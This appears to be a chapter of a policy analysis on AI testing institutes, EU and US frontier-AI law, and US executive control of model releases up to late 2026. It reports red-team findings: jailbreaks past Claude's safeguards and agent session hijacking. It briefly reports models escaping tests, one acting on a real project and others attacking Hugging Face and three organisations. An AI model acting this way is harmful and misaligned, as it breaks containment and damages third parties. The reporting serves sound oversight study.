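Governments already employ people who can do some of the outside checking that Anthropic and OpenAI say they want. Britain and the United States each announced an AI institute in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. But neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

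### Testing by consent

An institute usually starts by making an agreement with a company, which then lets the institute's staff use a new model before release, sometimes in a version that refuses fewer requests. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities and try to get past its safeguards. They report the results to the company, brief their own government, and may later publish some findings.

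Companies have good reasons to agree to testing, since they get skilled testers and a favourable result from a government may reassure customers more than a company's own word. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the British institute's staff of roughly 100, who come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Some of them can probably judge better than most company employees whether a model's advice on a weapon would work.

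*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when an institute and a company disagree about safety. For example, an institute might find that a new model gives correct help with one step in making a nerve agent in 5 percent of attempts. The company might consider this tolerable because an attacker could not tell the good answers from the bad ones. The institute could disagree and tell ministers, who could telephone the chief executive, but the company could still release the model on schedule.

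Access is the central problem because an institute without it can do little that a university could not. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, so an institute adds most when it sees the model while the company can still change it, with the safeguards reduced and enough time to test it thoroughly. A company can keep its promise of early access and still offer only a few days with a version that refuses most of the relevant questions. Most of the developers that promised early access at Bletchley had reportedly still not offered it five months later.

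Other outsiders besides governments also want access to companies' models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators such as METR, and for the security researchers who use models to find and repair flaws. A government that insists on seeing a model first may delay access for the other two groups.

### Britain's institute

Britain's institute began as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. In June 2023 the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit that November, and began testing frontier models the same month.

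In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change affected the institute's public image more than its testing, because it had studied chemical, biological and cyber risks from the start. The new name also suited the government's aims of attracting AI investment and staying close to the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

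Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting leading technical staff to the civil service, although private companies pay more. The institute has developed expertise but is not a regulator, and the roles of tester and regulator may conflict because companies may be less open with testers who could later fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation increase.

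### The American centre

The American institute started with a similar purpose and much less money. It is part of NIST, the standards body that Clark had suggested for measuring AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release (Feiner, *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*).

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to protect American companies from what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation. Its staff therefore had to examine American companies while protecting some of their interests.

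The administration expanded the testing, although it might have been expected to let it lapse. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the government early access to their models. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links the agreements to officials' alarm at the hacking ability of Anthropic's new model, Mythos. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies supplied versions with weaker safeguards for these tests.

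The US centre had a small budget and no stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader.

The centre had also stopped publishing its research. In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that companies as well as policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. Secrecy may be justified for the details of a cyberattack, but it is harder to justify withholding a general account of what the centre tested and whether the companies fixed the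 problems. Without that account, nobody outside government can tell whether the testing is any good.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a bigger change, a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science and cyber advisers because the White House had found it difficult to coordinate with the Commerce Department.

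According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics worried that politicians might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that officials closer to the president would get more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A test result is more likely to affect a decision if the decision-maker hears about it directly, but the public has more reason to doubt a reassuring result from people who work for the president, especially when they publish no evidence.

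### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024. Anthropic gave them an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Each institute ran its own tests, on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the results with those of models already on sale, including Anthropic's previous version and OpenAI's o1-preview. Their joint report of November 2024 gave these scores, among others:

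| Test | Institute | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Most of these differences are small. On the public hacking challenges, the new model solved 13 of 40 (32.5 percent), one fewer than the model that scored 35 percent. The scores suggest that the new model was somewhat better than its rivals at some tasks, with no sudden jump in danger. Comparing it with existing models was useful because a government that already tolerates one model has less reason to worry about another with nearly the same abilities.

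American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks on Anthropic's model, and most of them worked against its built-in safeguards. The testers noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. This would have been alarming if the model could have given a novice real help with a biological weapon, but it mattered much less because Anthropic judged the model's abilities to be below its threshold for stronger protections.

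The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but their report, published four weeks after the release, describes no resulting change to the model. The test gave Anthropic a second opinion and gave both governments practice. It did not show whether a company would delay a launch at an institute's request. The institutes also warned that they had limited time and resources, so other testers might find greater capabilities in the model.

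Joint work in 2025 had clearer effects. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after American and British staff tested their systems. According to OpenAI, CAISI staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a customer's behalf, and combined them with a trick for manipulating the AI. This let them take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

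Voluntary testing probably works best for problems like this one, where the flaw was specific, the company wanted to fix it, and the fix did not delay a product by months. The arrangement would be much harder to sustain if testers found that a whole model was too dangerous to sell.

### What the institutes have found

Britain's AI Security Institute published its first broad account of two years of testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person an hour. By the time of the report, they completed more than 40 percent. In cybersecurity, they had gone from completing tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience to completing some that usually require more than ten years. The institute estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

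These figures are valuable because the testers have no product to sell and applied similar tests to several companies' models. But the figures cover only tasks that testers could set and mark. METR, using other tasks and later models, has measured a doubling time about half as long, so a government should not rely on any single rate.

The institute's most consistent finding is that models' safeguards can be bypassed. The Star reported in May 2026 that staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, and had got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. But safeguards have become harder to bypass. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model, and more than seven hours in the newer one.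 That much work would put off many people but would not stop a determined expert.

AI models became better at hacking very quickly in 2026. The institute tests these skills on cyber ranges, practice networks that a model tries to take over. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

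The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is probably higher.

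OpenAI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. The results also mean that the institute has no range hard enough to distinguish these models from stronger ones. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. An institute's tests can help potential targets prepare in this way even if the company changes nothing.

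The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two leading Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap also holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a downloadable model could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. If users removed that model's safeguards, nobody could restore them on every copy.

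Some of the institutes' work needs no special access. In a study published in *Science*, British researchers and their colleagues measured how well 19 language models changed people's political opinions, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without the company's consent because anyone can download them. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Lutnick used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI, but it would have been more convincing from a body with no duty to promote American companies.

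Government testing also has risks. In July 2026, a model that the British institute was testing acted against a real software project outside the test.

### The request to put American agencies first

By September 2026, Britain's institute was well funded and respected, but it still lost access to a leading model. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released a model without British testing for the first time. A likely reason emerged two weeks later, when Koopman (2026) reported in City AM, in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the institute.

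*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to examine new models and make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. He said the government expected this "because they're American companies".

This makes some sense because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives whoever has it first a chance to repair them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal the model. But Britain uses much of the same software, so a delay leaves British hospitals and banks exposed for longer. It also removes an experienced second team of testers when the company could most easily act on their findings. The two institutes had worked together since 2024 partly because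 each might notice what the other missed.

The White House made a request, not an order, but the companies had reason not to refuse it lightly. Earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. When Britain asked for an exemption, officials put its chances at zero, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026).

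The administration soon reversed course. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the British institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without British testing at least 15 days before that report.

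British testing therefore requires both a company willing to share its model and a home government willing to let it. In this case, a developer that had cooperated with Britain for years stopped when its own government asked it to. People had worried mostly about whether companies would be willing.

The MPs on the committee list ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to demand access and to stop a release. A law requiring access would help against a reluctant company that wants British customers. It would help less in a dispute like the one in September, because if American law forbids a company to share a model, the company can obey both countries' laws only by staying out of the British market. The committee acknowledges that most of the firms building the most advanced models are in America and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

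Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help private British testing firms set up and win government contracts, and to lead research on problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. These are sensible ways for the institute to stay useful during a dispute, but they cannot replace early testing, because ministers would not learn from a research programme what next month's model can do.

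### The network and the agency of 2018

The institutes cooperate through an international network, which nine countries and the European Union formed the membership of when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods. The UK AI Security Institute now calls the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes have.

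China is not a member of the network, even though the early research agendas expressed more concern about its rivalry with the United States than about any other country's. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes. It is more a coalition of existing organisations than a laboratory with its own testers, and it has no known agreements for early access to Chinese companies' models.

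The closest equivalent to these institutes in Dafoe's 2018 agenda was a safety agency that would look after common standards, the weakest of the four international bodies he described. Governments instead built separate national institutes, each answering to its own ministers. This difference mattered in September 2026, when an American official treated early knowledge of a model as an advantage for his own country. An international agency might also have had trouble getting access, but it would not have represented a single country's interests.

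The institutes supply part of the common standards that Dafoe wanted. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the free testing software that Britain's institute developed, and so do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. If two countries run the same test in the same way, they can at least agree on a model's score.

Governments have not agreed on which test scores are too high. Despite their promise at Seoul, companies still set their own thresholds, and the MPs listed the lack of a definition of acceptable risk as the first gap. An institute can report that a model took over a well-defended network in all 12 attempts, but without an agreed threshold it cannot say whether that result breaks any rule.

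## Law and state control, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have written parts of company practice into law. Large developers must now assess their most dangerous models, publish safety frameworks or both, and can be fined if they do not. The testing institutes have no common threshold, and none of these laws sets one. The American federal government passed no such law, but in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models.

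These measures give governments very different amounts of control. A government can build AI itself by owning or directing a project. It can command the companies that build AI by deciding which models they may train or sell. Or it can leave those decisions to the companies and check what they build by demanding documents, running tests and punishing broken promises.

### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

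The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* also requires them to evaluate the models, including through adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. American companies had promised the White House this kind of testing in 2023, and the Act made it mandatory in Europe.

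The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts supplied the details in a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, but following the code is the simplest way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

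That chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts from a safety framework much like the ones companies already had. The framework's capability levels must be measurable, and each major risk must have at least one level that the company's model has not reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest level already reached.

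According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk three months before the code appeared, but it agreed to assess a very similar danger in Europe when it signed.

Suppose a signatory wants to start selling a new model on 1 June. It must settle its framework by 18 May and, within five business days of doing so, send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must complete a full risk assessment before the launch. By 1 June, it must also send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's answers from each test. If the AI Office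 thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to three weeks later, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for going ahead.

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. This is close to the promise that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026, and the European rule makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, and might try to make the definition depend on what its rivals do. The AI Office could object that such a definition was not justified.

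Under the code, a signatory may revise its framework at any time if it records how and why. The record makes a convenient last-minute change easier to notice, but the code does not forbid one. CSET is therefore a little too optimistic when it argues that having to define their tolerance for risk in advance stops companies from adjusting it just before a release.

The code gives independent evaluators more than most company promises do. Once a model is on the market, the company must normally give enough evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it can rarely delay their findings by more than 30 business days. By contrast, when METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that relied on secret information.

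The public learns much less than the AI Office does. CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only under limited conditions. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to have 100 people. They had written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

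### The Commission's powers and first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Its powers include demanding information, testing a model, requiring safeguards and ordering a company to withdraw a model from the European market (European Commission, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

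The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and says it may use its powers if these are not enough. Christoph describes a useful step in between. If a company voluntarily offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding on that company and take no further action.

Christoph also compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others fairly quickly, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger and more experienced than the AI Office is.

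The first cases may concern models that were not yet on sale. One would cover the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and the other a Claude model that, according to Anthropic, reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

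*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code partly supports this view, because signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. It also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that a model causes.

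The companies can reply that a voluntary code cannot extend a law to activities that the law exempts. This argument seems strongest for an experimental model that never goes on sale in Europe, and weaker for a model that its developer was about to release there. If the companies are right, the EU can regulate a model's release but has little power over the tests done before it.

### California and New York

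On 29 September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, share assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

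New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The laws of the two states resemble each other much more than they resemble Europe's:

| | European Union | California | New York |
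|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same revenue threshold |
| Framework | Required by the code, though a company may comply another way | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one |
| Testing | Must evaluate models, including by adversarial testing | Must assess risks as its own framework describes | Must assess risks as its own framework describes |
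| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the American states, companies must follow rules they write themselves, as a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 confirms for California. A company can change a rule it finds inconvenient, but breaking the rule before changing it is illegal.

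The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the laws cover. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, California would have to prove 600 violations to match the largest European fine. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its own from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a court order to hand over internal documents than about a fine.

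California's law covers models that companies use only internally. An earlier draft would have made companies publish their risk assessments for these models. The final version requires them to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. California therefore has a clearer way than the EU to learn about a model's risks before its release.

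New York's law has an advantage not shown in the table, which is that it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might specify what a framework must contain, or how a company should measure a "severe" risk. Companies could then no longer protect themselves by promising little. Much will depend on whether the office, which is part of a department that regulates banks, hires people who understand AI.

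### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts.

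An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Either agencies must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress must pass a statute that overrides it. The order did not stop New York from completing its law three months later.

Trump complained that companies would face "50 discordant" sets of rules. The worry is reasonable in general, since a small company may struggle to follow many different laws, but it is less convincing for frontier safety, where the laws cover only very large companies and New York rewrote its own to match California's. Newsom defended SB 53 partly by pointing to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Overriding the state laws without passing a federal one would leave American developers with few binding safety duties at home.

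### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the Trump administration resisted regulation by the states, it began to pressure AI companies itself. Its first big dispute of 2026 was about how the military could use AI it had bought. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

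At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that restricts how defence contractors can use its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Any customer can refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. The label went further, because it put pressure on Anthropic through other companies' purchases. Still, the government was trying to control how a finished model was used. It did not tell Anthropic which models to train or stop the company from selling them to the public.

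### The June order on early access

In spring 2026 the administration also became more worried about AI models that could hack. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft reportedly would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release, while the order Trump signed on 2 June gives it up to 30 days.

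The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The government also helps choose those partners.

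Under the order, the 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, although news reports often say they end at public release. If those partners then had two weeks to repair their systems, the government could have access to the model 44 days before the public. The process also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model.

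The White House finished the detailed framework by early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House had invited companies to a meeting about it, but that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any information about the framework. The public therefore does not know which kinds of model it covers, how long a review takes or how a company can dispute the result.

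### Two models withdrawn and one limited

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules limiting the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Export controls can restrict access to a model even within the United States. Foreign nationals live and work there, and anyone with an account can use an online model. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone to keep it from foreign nationals.

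The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so at first. This was formally a request, but Anthropic's experience had shown what the government could do to a company that released a model officials were worried about.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. American law does not require a company to get permission before it sells an AI model. But if the government can pull a model off the market after launch, a sensible company will first find out whether the government objects, so a legally voluntary review starts to work like a compulsory one.

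The government denies creating a licensing system. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry" and contrasts this with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down approach.

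This denial is accurate, but it applies only to what that section of the order authorises. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore force Anthropic to withdraw its models without contradicting the order.

Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government, but it did not let officials keep a model off the market. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this requirement as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI before Trump revoked it. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 some people in the industry were wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation.

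There is some reason to think companies have a real choice about taking part. Only one is known to have had to withdraw its models, and the withdrawal lasted 19 days, less time than the longest review. A company concerned only with lost sales might prefer to launch at once and risk a ban of that length. But it could not know in advance how long a ban would last, and customers who lose a product they depend on may not return. Companies with government contracts have more to lose, and TechTarget suggests that taking part may become an unofficial requirement for them.

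"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the position of the largest American developers, although the evidence covers only a few months. The best evidence against this description would be a company that released a highly capable model without a review and suffered no consequences. While the framework remains secret, outsiders may not be able to tell whether this has happened.

An ordinary licence would also give companies some protection, because applicants usually know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. But the June order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid the usual process for making rules and holding officials accountable.

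Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the order set up a workable system but did not make it compulsory. Congress could address both criticisms by passing a law with compulsory reviews, public criteria and a right of appeal, which would prevent companies from avoiding the reviews and officials from making up the rules as they went along.

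Such a law would face difficulties of its own, particularly for models that anyone can download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system should include protections for free speech in case they do. Requests and export controls let an administration put off these arguments, which may be part of their appeal.

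Some improvements would not need Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It suggests that research centres that already work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers should assess the models first. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. At present, a hospital or bank without early access cannot tell why the government chose a different hospital or bank.

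### Building, commanding and checking

Most of these measures let governments check what companies build. Governments have given companies orders less often, and those orders have concerned the sale and use of models more than their development.

| Measure | Build, command or check? |
|---|---|
| EU rules | Check, with a power to command that the Commission has not yet used |
| California's SB 53 | Check |
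| New York's RAISE Act | Check, from January 2027 |
| Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | An attempt to command how the military may use a model |
| June order and August framework | Check, with the company's consent |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Command |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | A request in form, close to a command in effect |

The EU has a broader formal power to order a model off the market than any the US government has claimed, and it has published rules for using that power. But the United States acted first, within days, using a vaguer power. American officials also have more influence over these companies than European officials do, because a company can leave the European market much more easily than it can leave its own country.

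None of the measures puts a government in charge of building frontier AI. The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all private companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* contrasts this with nuclear weapons and space exploration, which governments developed themselves.

Governments build some AI themselves. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute trains its own language models, though they are not among the most capable. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to train AI models for science using government data and supercomputers. The project is large, but it is meant to speed up research and does not replace the companies or take over their models. A government could be developing a frontier model in secret, but it would have trouble hiding the chips,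 electricity and engineers it needed.

A state could also take over development gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three possible routes: nationalising companies, starting an independent government project and forming a partnership with private developers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a government could centralise development under its direct control without literally nationalising a company. It might, for example, become one company's main customer, pay for its data centres and decide who may use its models. The American government has already claimed a say in who gets the most capable models first, but the companies still decide what to train and pay for the training themselves.

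## Why the agendas did not predict this

The researchers who wrote about AI governance between 2016 and 2018 knew that companies led the field. They worried about dangerous abilities, and some proposed tests and promises, but none wrote that company policies and model tests would become the main way of governing AI. Six explanations are plausible, and each should have left different evidence in what the researchers wrote and did.

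| Explanation | What to look for if it is right |
|---|---|
| They reasoned from nuclear weapons and great-power politics | Proposals copied from arms control, with little on how AI differs from weapons |
| They expected states to react sooner | Dates or probabilities for state control that events have overtaken |
| They underestimated private money | Doubts that companies could pay for advanced AI |
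| They did not picture general models with unknown abilities | Much about narrow programs and superhuman AI, and little about anything in between |
| They aimed at extreme risks and ideal institutions | More practical proposals from the same people when they wrote for another purpose |
| They helped to create the instruments | Authors joining companies and institutes before these adopted the policies |

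Many of these people worked together, saw the same AI systems and talked to the same colleagues. This makes the explanations easier to test, because a cause that affected everyone equally cannot explain why some of their documents come much closer to later policy than others.

### Nuclear weapons as a model

Nuclear history shaped the solutions Dafoe considered. The most powerful of his four international bodies took its name from the American proposals of 1946. In slides from 2019, he listed eleven lessons from attempts to control nuclear technology, including that scientists can be politically powerful, that radical proposals are possible, and that secrecy and fear bring power at home.

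But he did not think AI was much like a bomb. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that its challenges were "radically different", for two reasons. Nuclear energy had been useful but not crucial, whereas AI could transform every industry, so people would have much stronger reasons to develop it. The dangerous parts of nuclear technology were also easier to separate from the rest. The American planners of 1946 could identify steps in producing nuclear material that a country had little reason to take unless it was considering a weapon, and could propose controlling the sites where those steps happened. An AI agent built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one as well.

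Both differences are reasons to pay attention to the companies that build and sell AI. But the other precedents Dafoe suggested to Wiblin and Harris were the particle physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and international research on nuclear fusion, all of which governments set up and paid for. The nuclear explanation, as people usually put it, is too narrow, because he had looked beyond weapons, though still mostly at projects that states ran from the start. His choice of precedents still helps explain why he described four kinds of international body in detail and no kind of company policy.

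The nuclear comparison also had some use. According to CSET, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, said a country would need "a guarantee of safety" before giving up a winning weapon. Eighty years later, Anthropic and OpenAI set a similar condition for pausing AI development. Their main rivals had to stop too, and everyone had to be able to verify it.

### What recombinant DNA would have suggested

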